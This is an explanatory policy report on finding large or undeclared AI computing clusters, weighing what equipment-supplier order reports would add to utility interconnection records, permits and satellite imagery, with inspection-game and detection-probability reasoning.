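# What equipment supplier reports add to utility records, permits and satellite imagery in finding large AI clusters

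## The equipment behind an AI cluster and the records it leaves

An AI cluster is a group of AI chips at one site, networked to work on the same computation. Companies use clusters to train AI models and run them for customers. Cluster size is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip, or in megawatts (MW) of electric power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of proposed AI treaties, use a round figure of about 10,000 H100-equivalents for 10 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the datasheet for a complete Nvidia server to estimate about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 13 MW for 10,000. It also estimates that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so the amount of heavy equipment needed for a given amount of computing falls as chips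 improve.

The largest sites are far bigger. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest, at about 1,037 MW. That is more than the city of San Diego draws on average, which is about 800 MW. The ranking counts only the computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%.

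Most data centers that house clusters of computers attract no suspicion. US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). An estimate from the same year put the number of data centers above 10 MW at roughly 500 worldwide. A building that houses a 10,000-chip cluster can therefore look like many lawful data centers.

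### Why anyone would look for an undeclared cluster

Operators usually announce large sites because they want customers and investors to know about them. But a rule that burdens large clusters gives some operators a reason not to announce them. If a government requires companies to declare their clusters, or to submit the models they train for testing, a company can escape the rule by leaving one cluster off its declaration.

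Export controls create a similar problem abroad. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and that a smuggled chip has to end up in a building somewhere. Records of chip ownership are incomplete enough that smuggled chips could go unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. By their account, hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner.

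Finding AI clusters would matter more under a treaty that restricts them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two violations that parties would need to detect, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. The strictest limit is in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban any concentration above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw about 20 kilowatts, a load that requires no heavy equipment. Reports from equipment makers could therefore help find only clusters hundreds of times larger.

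### What the equipment does

An AI site gets electricity from the public grid, from generators on the site, or both. Electricity that an operator generates and uses on site, without passing it through the utility's meter, is called behind-the-meter power. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) also covers off-grid "bridge power", which usually means temporary generation that runs a site until a grid connection is ready.

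Transmission lines run at high voltage to reduce energy loss, and power transformers lower the voltage in stages to a level that servers can use. Switchgear is the set of breakers and switches that routes power around the site and cuts off a faulty section before the fault spreads. A 100 MW data center needs large transformers and high-capacity switchgear, and sometimes a new substation to house them (IFP, *How to Build an AI Data Center*, 2024).

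A gas turbine burns natural gas in compressed air, and the hot gas spins a shaft that drives a generator. Developers install turbines where the grid cannot supply enough power or cannot do so soon enough. Backup generators, typically diesel, start when the main supply fails, and batteries supply power until the generators are running.

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that fits 72 AI chips into a cabinet a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts. An ordinary data center rack commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Air cannot remove such concentrated heat, so liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries it to a water loop. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, then cools that water. Some chillers pass the heat to a cooling tower, where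 water evaporates, while others use fans to pull outside air across their coils. Both kinds of heat-removal equipment have to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them.

### One project, from land purchase to operation

Stargate Abilene in Texas, which runs OpenAI's workloads, is a well-documented example. It occupies 875 acres, its builders planned for about two years of construction, and about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. By November 2026 Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 824 MW, or about a million H100-equivalents. A project of this kind normally creates all the records described below, though not all of them are public for Abilene.

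The first record is the deed to the land, which the county keeps. It names the buyer, but the buyer is often a subsidiary that few people would recognize.

The next record is the interconnection request, an application to a utility or grid operator to connect a large new load or generator. The utility or grid operator holds the request, which states how much power the applicant wants, where and by when. This makes it one of the earliest signs of a site's eventual size. These requests have become a bottleneck. Axios' *Energy regulators push for faster AI data center grid connections* (2026) reported that in June 2026 federal regulators ordered six grid regions, covering more than 200 million people, to show how they would connect AI data centers faster. A large data center takes 18 to 36 months to site, build and commission, while the transmission lines to feed it take five to ten years, according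 to Quartz (2026). Some developers respond by generating their own power first. The plan for Abilene was to start with on-site gas generation and add a grid connection later.

The developer then needs permits. A local building department holds the plans for the structures, and an air-quality regulator holds the application for anything that burns fuel. Air permits can be very informative. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, Amazon's building program for Anthropic, list 238 diesel emergency generators. Federal law imposes heavy permitting requirements on any site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that threshold within hours, so operators keep diesel for emergencies. However, Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them.

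Developers often order equipment around the same time or earlier. Transformers, switchgear, generators and cooling systems frequently take more than a year to arrive, and developers plan construction around those waits, according to the law firm Troutman (2025). An order can therefore exist before there is anything to photograph. Only the maker and the buyer see the record of it, unless a contract or a regulator requires them to share it. Hubbell, a US supplier of electrical equipment, tracks its data center business closely enough to report that purchases had risen 80% since 2025, according to Penrod (2026). A sales figure for investors is much less detailed than a list of customers and addresses, but it suggests that makers already sort some orders the way a reporting rule would require.

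Delivery produces freight documents, which the carrier and the maker keep, and a customs declaration if the equipment crosses a border. Somebody must now give a physical address, even if the original order named only a contractor's office.

Anyone with a satellite image can see construction. Epoch AI measures the chillers and cooling towers in such images to estimate a site's power, then checks the estimate against permits and company statements. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a database covering 13 large US sites. A year later the database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing hardware. Epoch AI has no legal power to demand information, which suggests that large, openly built sites are fairly easy to find. However, its leads come largely from company announcements and news reports, and it warns that sites under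 100 MW are harder to find.

Finally, the site starts to draw power, and the utility's meter records the load each month. If the power is generated behind the meter, the utility has no such reading, but a gas supplier will have a record of the fuel it delivered.

Governments and researchers already use utility records, permits and satellite imagery to find clusters. Equipment orders are the only major records in this sequence that they mostly cannot see.

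### What supplier reporting would require

Under supplier reporting, makers of heavy electrical and cooling equipment must tell an authority about certain orders, buyers and delivery sites. A report needs at least six facts to be of any use in finding a cluster.

| Field | What the maker would state | What an authority could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Legal name of the company placing the order | Trace its ownership |
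| End user | The company that will operate the equipment, if different | Connect a contractor's order to the operator behind it |
| Delivery site | Address or coordinates | Order an image, check for permits or send an inspector |
| Rating | Capacity of each unit, in megawatts or a similar unit | Judge how large a load it could serve |
| Quantity | Number of units | Estimate the size of the whole site |
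| Date | Dates of order and expected delivery | Estimate when the site could start running |

Supplier reports need a separate line for the end user, which may not be the company named on the order. At Abilene, OpenAI uses the computing, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner, and Crusoe is developing the campus. A transformer order could name OpenAI, Oracle, Crusoe or an electrical contractor.

Analysts also need to interpret the rating and quantity of the equipment ordered. A cluster with 10 MW of computing hardware needs 12 to 14 MW at the transformers, including cooling and other overheads. In a fully duplicated design, where every power component has a complete spare, the operator buys 24 to 28 MW of capacity. An analyst who assumed that all the capacity ordered was for computing hardware would overestimate the cluster's size by more than a factor of two.

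As far as published law shows, no government requires supplier reporting for AI facilities as of early December 2026. The closest US measure is an executive order of August 26, 2026, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). (It is numbered 14420 in the White House text and 14421 in later coverage.) It applies to much of the same equipment, including substation transformers, turbines and backup generators, but not to chillers or local distribution facilities. To protect the grid from sabotage, the order bans purchases of foreign-made equipment linked to certain foreign entities where the Energy Secretary finds an undue risk. It does not require makers to report their orders.

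The Energy Department can license purchases that the order otherwise prohibits. An applicant would presumably have to describe the buyer, the equipment and its destination, so the department might collect some of the same facts for a narrow class of imports. The scope depends on rules due by December 24, 2026. In September the department was still asking for comments on how to define "foreign-produced", according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026).

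Most other US reporting efforts seek information from data center operators. The federal energy statistics agency identified 196 companies for voluntary pilot surveys on data center energy use (EIA, 2026). ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), from an advocacy group, urges Congress to make such reporting mandatory. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) includes a California bill that would have owners or operators estimate their water use under penalty of perjury, and a Colorado bill that would have operators file annual reports. One federal bill, however, concerns equipment supply. H.R. 3638 would have the Energy Department periodically assess electrical supply chains. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2025) describes assessments of trends and vulnerabilities and doesn't mention individual orders.

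Reports from operators do little to expose an operator that is hiding something. The main appeal of supplier reporting is that it would put the duty to report on a company that normally has no stake in the secret. Researchers have done little with the idea so far. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the detection methods in eight treaty proposals into categories such as satellite surveillance, power monitoring and whistleblower protection, but had no category for reports from equipment suppliers. Baker and colleagues, whose work is among the eight, suggest that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden data centers. However, they give the idea only two sentences and list it among supplementary methods, which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent.

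Whether that judgment is right depends partly on who is hiding the cluster. A domestic evader is a company or group that hides a cluster from its own government's rules. A treaty party is a state that has agreed to limits on AI computing. It might break them in secret through a covert project, which means building or keeping one or more undeclared clusters. The question is how much the supplier's record would help an authority that already has the existing sources, and against which of the two.

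## How to measure what one more source adds

Suppose a government already reads utility records, permits and satellite images, and wants to know what supplier reports would contribute. The useful measure is the marginal detection probability, which is the rise in the chance of finding a cluster when the government adds one source to those it already uses. It is the product of two chances:

*marginal detection probability = P(existing sources all miss the cluster) × P(supplier reports reveal it, given that they all miss)*

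If existing sources miss 20% of clusters and supplier reports would reveal a quarter of those, adding the reports raises the chance of detection from 80% to 85%. Reports about the other 80% of clusters do not add to this gain, because the government would have found those clusters anyway.

A supplier program could therefore detect most of the clusters in a country and still add almost nothing. Medical researchers have the same problem with new blood tests. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a review of tests for heart patients, warns that a marker can be strongly associated with later heart trouble and still add nothing to a model that includes age, diabetes and kidney function, because those variables already provide the same information. In *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, Austin and Steyerberg (2012) ran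 simulations and found that a new marker improved a model less when the model was already more accurate. According to *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, the right comparison is between the old markers alone and the old markers plus the new one, not between the new marker and the old ones.

### Independent and correlated misses

The three cases below are illustrations with invented numbers.

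| Illustration | Clusters that existing sources miss | Share of those that suppliers reveal | Gain in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 2.7% | 60% | 1.6 points |
| Correlated misses, suppliers see half | 30% | 50% | 15 points |
| Correlated misses, suppliers see few | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |

In the case with independent misses, utility records, permits and imagery each find 70% of clusters, and a cluster missed by one source is no more likely to be missed by another. The chance that all three miss a cluster is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so even a good supplier source can add very few. In the other two cases, all three sources tend to miss the same clusters, and the combined miss rate stays at 30%.

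The supplier source could detect about 60% of all clusters in each of the three cases, even though the gain from adding it differs. If suppliers see half of the clusters that existing sources miss, the supplier source would reach that rate by also detecting 64% of the clusters that existing sources find. If suppliers see few of the missed clusters, it would have to detect 84% of those already found. The gain is ten times as large in the first of these cases as in the second.

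Correlated misses occur when the same fact about a site causes several sources to miss it. For example, if an operator fills a disused aluminum smelter with AI chips, the utility sees the kind of large, steady load it has always served there, and the permit file and satellite images both show a smelter. Supplier reports would help only if they didn't miss the site for the same reason. The operator may have fewer transformers to order, since a smelter may already have its own, but would probably still need new cooling equipment.

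Small size has a similar effect. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 10 MW cluster needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square meters. At 1 MW, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. The smaller cluster's electrical load is also less conspicuous, so satellite, aerial and power monitoring all become less effective together. Combining independent methods does raise the chance of detection, as they say, but their own analysis suggests that these methods are far from independent.

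Analysts have a few measured detection rates for imagery, but no published work appears to have measured how often supplier reports would reveal a cluster that existing sources miss. Nuclear inspectors have a similar gap. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues describe estimating the chance of detecting secret sites as an unsolved task. They suggest starting with the rate for declared nuclear facilities, where full safeguards miss about 10% of violations, and reducing the detection rate in proportion if inspectors use only some of the available measures. They concede that validating the result is hardly possible. They also suggest dividing the number of undetected past violations by the number of all past violations, but this requires a count of the cases that nobody found, and very few violations are known.

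A government could get a better estimate by asking analysts to find lawful data centers using only existing sources, then checking whether equipment makers' records would have revealed the ones they missed. This trial would probably overstate how much the records help, since lawful operators have little reason to disguise their orders.

### The evader's choice of route

Averages over past clusters can also mislead because an evader chooses where and how to build. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of inspections. They use inspection games, which are mathematical models in which an inspector checks whether another party obeys a rule that it may gain by breaking. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) design inspections on the assumption that any violator takes account of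 what the inspector can see.

Baker and colleagues conclude that an AI verification system's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly its chance on the route where the evader is least likely to be caught. To see how this affects the value of a new source, suppose an evader can put a cluster in a converted factory or at a remote site with its own gas turbines. Existing sources would find the cluster 40% of the time at the factory and 70% of the time at the remote site, so the evader picks the factory.

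| Effect of supplier reports | Factory | Remote site | Evader picks | Gain in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | 70% | Factory | – |
| Better coverage of remote sites | 40% | 90% | Factory | 0 points |
| Some coverage of factories | 60% | 70% | Factory | 20 points |
| Strong coverage of factories | 85% | 70% | Remote site | 30 points |

Supplier reports that reveal turbine orders for remote sites add nothing here, because the evader would not have built there anyway. Covering the route the evader would have chosen does help, but the next-safest route always limits the gain. Strong coverage of factories, for example, adds 30 points rather than the 45 it would add if the evader didn't move to the remote site.

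Underwater data centers are an example of a hiding method that may not be worth much effort to monitor. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that a state could in principle run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but that the hands-on repairs a large training run needs would be extremely difficult there. They consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings much easier ways to hide a cluster. While those easier methods remain available, better monitoring of cable-laying ships would raise the overall chance of detection only slightly.

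Covering a route can still be useful if it forces the evader onto a more expensive one. In the model of Listner and colleagues, the state's expected payoff from a route is *dβ − b(1 − β)*, where *β* is the chance that inspectors miss the violation, *b* is the penalty if they catch it, and *d* is the benefit if they do not. The benefit is larger for routes that are technically easy, fast and cheap. Suppose the penalty is 1 and inspectors would miss a violation on either of two routes 60% of the time. A cheap route with a benefit of 1 has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. A slow and costly route with a benefit of 0.5 has a payoff of 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1. If supplier reports cut the miss rate on the cheap route to 40%, its payoff falls to −0.2. Both routes then have negative payoffs, so the state does best by obeying the rule, even though detection on the costly route has not improved.

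The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, already plans by mapping the plausible paths by which a state could acquire weapons material. Pathfinder, a software tool described in *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026), then sets detection targets for the steps on each path so that the path as a whole meets a coverage goal. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) applies an inspection game to a uranium enrichment plant, in which an inspector with a limited budget faces an opponent who can choose among several violations.

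Supplier reporting would need the same treatment, because evaders can read a reporting law and adapt to it. If the law covers transformers rated above 10 MW, an evader can order several 5 MW units instead. An analyst should therefore work out the evader's best route after the law takes effect and apply the formula to that route.

### Few covert sites among many lawful orders

A source also has to help find covert sites without producing too many false leads. Reports about heavy equipment would mostly concern lawful buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten list ordinary data centers, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospital campuses among the sites with steady loads. They also cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

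Suppose that makers file 5,000 reports in a year, each about a different site, and that 5 of the sites are covert AI clusters. A screening method flags 80% of covert sites and wrongly flags 2% of lawful ones. It flags 4 of the 5 covert sites, and about 100 of the 4,995 lawful ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged site is covert:

*P(covert | flagged) = (0.80 × 5) / (0.80 × 5 + 0.02 × 4,995) ≈ 4 / 104 ≈ 3.8%*

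The flag raises the chance that a site is covert almost fortyfold, from 0.1%, but 96% of the flagged sites are still not covert. Better sensitivity would barely help, because a method that caught all 5 covert sites would give 5 true leads among 105. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% would nearly double the share of true leads, to 7.4%.

A list of 104 sites is still far easier to work through than a list of 5,000. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests using cheap methods with many false alarms to pick out suspect locations, then expensive, reliable ones to settle each case. If a follow-up check flagged 90% of the covert sites and only 5% of the lawful ones, it would leave about 9 sites, an average of 3.6 of them covert.

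Supplier reports are most valuable for the sites that existing sources miss. To follow up on those sites, the authority needs a check that works even when a site is disguised, such as visiting it or asking the buyer where the equipment went. A satellite image is cheap and the obvious next step, but an analyst who checks the converted smelter against an image and a permit file will probably clear it.

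### Four kinds of value

The formula measures only the discovery of unknown sites. Supplier reports could also help in three other ways, so a program that scores poorly on discovery may still be worth having.

A supplier report may reveal a site earlier than other sources do. Since orders often precede construction, the same cluster might appear in supplier records in January and in satellite images in October. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) models cases where timing matters by making the inspector's loss and the violator's profit proportional to the time before detection. The formula can account for timing if the analyst sets a deadline for detection. Existing sources might miss only 10% of clusters if the deadline is the day a cluster starts running, but 60% if it is a year earlier. Supplier reports could then add much more at the earlier deadline, when an authority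 may still be able to stop the chips from being installed.

Supplier reports may also identify the owner or estimate the size of a site that the authority has already found. Chip records often can't be matched to site records. Epoch AI traced most frontier AI chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had identified facilities housing only 15% of the world's total. An equipment order that names both an end user and a delivery address could link the two kinds of record. This would not raise the detection rate, since the site was already known, but it could show whether an unexplained building belongs to a cloud company or to a firm that has declared no clusters.

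Finally, an authority can use supplier records to check a declaration. Baker describes how Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, and told the IAEA it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping documents listed its intended use as acid filtration. The agency also asked for deliveries to stop after the destruction of a building at Dair Alzour, which the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret nuclear reactor. The IAEA already knew of the building, so the documents were useful because they contradicted Syria's explanation for the barite. An AI operator that declares a 20 MW site but takes delivery of 100 MW of chillers would have a similar discrepancy to explain.

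### When a source is decisive

A source is decisive if adding it raises the chance of detection, or the strength of suspicion about a particular site, from below the level needed for action to at or above it. The test applies to a specific evader using the best remaining way to avoid detection.

One natural level for the chance of detection is the point above which a party does better to obey the rule than to break it. Avenhaus derives it from a simple game in which obeying is worth 0, an undetected violation is worth *d* to the violator, and a detected one brings a penalty of *b*. Obeying is the better choice if the chance of detection is greater than *d / (b + d)*. The inspector therefore needs a detection rate above 50% if the gain equals the penalty, above 75% if the gain is three times the penalty, and above 90% if it is nine times the penalty. False alarms raise the required rate, because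 a party that expects to be accused even when it is innocent gains less from obeying.

In the illustration where suppliers see half of the correlated misses, detection rises from 70% to 85%. That increase is enough to deter an evader whose gain is three times the penalty, but not one whose gain is nine times the penalty. Where misses are independent, existing sources already find 97.3% of clusters, which is enough to deter both evaders, so adding a supplier source doesn't change either one's decision. An increase of only 1.5 points could be enough to deter an evader if existing sources fell just short of the required detection rate.

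Governments usually choose their standards rather than derive them from a formula. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material from declared facilities. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the two sides disagreed over the number of inspections. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes each side's number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Anyone who claims that supplier reports would be decisive therefore needs to say which standard they are assuming.

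Whether a supplier report raises suspicion enough to act on depends on what the authority wants to do next. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, from asking for clarification and running a focused investigation to demanding a temporary pause of AI clusters and imposing partial penalties. The 3.8% suspicion from the screening example would probably justify a letter to the buyer, but it would not justify shutting down a site, because the authority would be wrong about 24 times out of 25.

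## What utility records and permits show and miss

A cluster that buys grid power is hard to keep out of the utility's records, because nobody can draw 50 MW from a transmission line without requesting it first. Most construction also needs permits. Supplier reports matter where these records fail to reveal a cluster.

### From application to meter reading

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid in most of the state. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) explains how a large load, a site with a peak demand of at least 75 MW, gets connected. The customer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines, pays a fee, and gives its peak demand and the date it wants power. Since December 2025 the customer has also had to submit a load commissioning plan, a schedule of how demand will rise to the peak. The transmission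 company passes the request to ERCOT, which assigns it a number. Before December 2025 the procedure covered only loads due to connect within two years. It now covers later ones too, so a request can reach ERCOT well before anyone clears the land.

Engineers then study whether the grid can carry the load, so they need to know what kind of load it is. A customer that switches its plan from a data center to a hydrogen plant may need a new study. Data centers and cryptocurrency mines tend to disconnect during ordinary voltage swings, so ERCOT makes both fill in a survey about their equipment. ERCOT therefore usually learns that a site will be full of computers, but not whether they will train AI models or mine bitcoin.

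After ERCOT approves the studies, the customer has 180 days to sign the agreements, provide financial security and authorize construction of the connection. ERCOT checks that it can measure the load remotely before it lets the site draw power. After that, a transmission company that notices a customer exceeding its agreed demand must tell ERCOT. This could draw attention to a data center that secretly doubled in size behind the same connection, even without an AI regulator.

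The request goes to the transmission company and ERCOT, and the studies also go to other transmission companies that the new load would affect. The public instead gets a monthly chart that groups the megawatts by stage of approval.

Once the site is running, its electricity use can also reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the telltale pattern as a high load that barely changes between day and night. A cluster that draws a constant 10 MW uses 87,600 megawatt-hours in a year, as does an office complex that peaks at 25 MW but averages 10 MW. Yearly or monthly totals would not distinguish the two, but hourly readings would, because only the cluster uses as much power at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m.

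Many other customers also run day and night, and their number grows quickly as the cluster shrinks.

| Cluster size | Constant load | Data centers of at least this size worldwide | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | About 1,325 to 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
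| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size US businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten take the data center counts from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim. The range for 10 MW is a 70% confidence interval and is probably too low, because the underlying data omitted some corporate and Chinese facilities. Pilz and Heim gave no count for 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten set bounds for it using the counts for larger and smaller sites.

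An authority could plausibly check every steady 10 MW load in one country by hand, but it could not check every steady 1 MW load. Even a much larger load could be a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI cluster. The 137 mines that the US government has counted average 75 MW each, and some reach 500 MW.

### Requests for sites that may never exist

Interconnection requests reveal plans, many of which are not serious. ERCOT's large-load queue grew from 63 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It reached 438 GW in late May 2026, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*, which calls the underlying project details hazy. By August the queue held about 474 GW, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand, and data centers made up about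 90% of the queue (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026)).

By November 2025 ERCOT had seen only 5,302 MW of these loads running, or about 2% of the total. Most of the queue was less than a year old, so the other 98% isn't necessarily fictitious. Forecasts based on the queue imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but ERCOT itself says they are wrong because of the influx of data centers, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026).

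Some of the excess comes from developers who ask for power in several places but intend to build in only one. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large customers to tell the utility about any similar request in the state that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw their request to that utility. The requirement doesn't cover requests in other states, so a developer choosing between Texas and Ohio doesn't have to disclose the Ohio request.

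Speculative requests waste investigators' time, but they don't hide a real cluster the way a similar-looking factory does, because the cluster's request is still in the file with a location and a size. The remedy is to check each request, which Texas has begun to do. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers advancing through the queue and barred them from moving forward until it was finished. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, with a combined 200 GW of future demand (ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026)).

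Data center developers must disclose who owns and controls each project, how much electricity and what cooling it will use, and what generators they are building on site. According to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*, they must also prove they control the land and show purchase orders or delivery schedules for machinery that takes months or years to obtain. ERCOT staff will visit projects that are close to opening. ERCOT hopes to file its reports by December 10, 2026.

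Texas therefore already collects some of the documents that a supplier reporting law would cover, but only from buyers who want a grid connection. Reports from equipment makers would let ERCOT confirm that the purchase orders are genuine and help it remove speculators from the queue. The reports would help more in finding hidden clusters if they covered buyers who never joined the queue.

The audit also checks for a financial commitment of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. That is enough to discourage a speculator but would do little to deter someone who intends to build, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical cost of a gigawatt data center at about $30 billion, including chips.

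### Reporting rules beyond Texas

A national authority that wanted to search all US requests to connect large loads to the grid would have to combine records that regions may define and store differently. Most of the Texas grid is outside federal regulators' jurisdiction. For the rest of the country, the energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in October 2025 to consider rules for connecting large loads to interstate transmission lines. The proposal generally defined a large load as one above 20 MW, according to FERC. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that the orders FERC sent to grid operators in June 2026 do not impose a single national tariff. FERC sent one order to PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and a separate order to each of the other regions.

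The European Union's energy efficiency rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year to a European database. That threshold is 150 times lower than ERCOT's, and it applies to sites already in operation, not only to those asking for a new connection. But operators are responsible for reporting and could fail to file. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, and the public sees only totals, not figures for individual sites.

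Operators may not answer surveys even when they have nothing to hide. In April 2026 Texas agencies surveyed data center operators about their water use, electricity demand and any on-site power source. Inside Climate News reported that only 28 companies had responded by the time of the audit. In the letter ordering that audit, Abbott (2026) said it was necessary because some data centers had failed to comply with the survey. The federal energy statistics agency's pilot surveys are voluntary, so they are even easier to ignore.

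### Clusters that need no new request

A large cluster can fit under the 75 MW threshold. After cooling and other overheads, a site just below the limit could run 50 to 62 MW of computing hardware, or at least 50,000 H100s. The local utility would still have to connect and bill the site, but the site would avoid ERCOT's large-load studies and the questions that come with them. The December 2025 rules raised the threshold for loads next to power plants from 20 MW to 75 MW, the same as for other loads.

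An operator can also take over an existing grid connection. A site that has one must go through ERCOT's process again only if it raises its peak demand by 75 MW or more, or if it is a large site that moves its connection to a different circuit or adds one there. The owner of an average cryptocurrency mine could replace the mining machines with about 50,000 H100s without requesting more power. As with the converted smelter, metered power use would stay flat at the same level, and an order for cooling equipment might be the best remaining clue.

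Behind-the-meter power can bypass the utility partly or completely, depending on the arrangement. If a data center connects to an existing power plant that also serves the grid, the plant's owner already deals with the grid operator. In Texas, when the two sides offset the plant's output against the new load, Senate Bill 6 requires ERCOT to review the deal, and the state's utility commission must approve it. PJM has a similar category. FERC (2026), in its June order to PJM, used the term "co-located load" for a customer connected on the generator's side of the point where the plant meets the grid. A site with its own turbines and no grid connection appears in none of these records, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a relatively simple way to defeat power monitoring at any scale.

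Regulators seem unsure how much planned capacity will use on-site power. Texas is asking every project in its audit how much of its own power it will supply, which suggests the state doesn't already have a count. Epoch AI has found that data centers that start on their own generators almost always connect to the grid at some point, so for an ordinary company, behind-the-meter power mostly delays the utility record. The owner of a hidden cluster could choose never to connect, but would then spend more on fuel and spare generators and have less reliable power.

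Being off-grid used to be enough to make a site suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make off-grid sites normal. An authority would then have no utility meter readings for such a site and could no longer treat the missing grid connection as a warning sign.

### What permits disclose

Permits often fill this gap, because a generator that burns fuel needs one whether or not the site has a grid connection. Epoch AI finds permit applications for gas turbines especially informative. They often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, and the facility's address and owner. Other local documents can also help, such as the tax agreement for a data center that the developer Crusoe is building in Goodnight, Texas.

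Almost every data center also needs an air permit for its diesel backup generators. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and operators often install enough to run the whole site. Forty generators of 3 MW each would suggest a load of about 120 MW. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below the site's peak load, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. A company trying to hide a training cluster could also avoid needing the permit by not installing diesel generators, since it can save a model's progress and restart training after a power cut.

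Documents about cooling water can be just as precise. One permit document for a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, gives the flow through its cooling towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, or 4.396 kilowatts of heat:

*144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW*

That heat is a fair guide to the building's electrical load. Epoch AI independently estimated 210.5 MW from the number and size of the cooling fans. Estimating heat from water use works only where water evaporates in towers. Water records show much less use at sites with air-cooled chillers or closed loops that reuse their water.

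Permits describe plans, which can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025, so anyone relying on the permits would have expected the buildings too early. A more serious problem for detection is that a company can start work before it has approval, as xAI may have done with its gas turbines. A search of issued permits would then miss equipment that is already in place.

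Permits can be hard to find. Many US local governments put them online, and Epoch AI uses AI tools to search them, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that state and local laws differ, so some construction records are not public. A researcher also has to know which county to search and under what name, and the applicant may be a project company with no obvious link to its parent. Even a complete set of permits rarely identifies the company that will use the chips, because cloud providers often keep their rental contracts secret.

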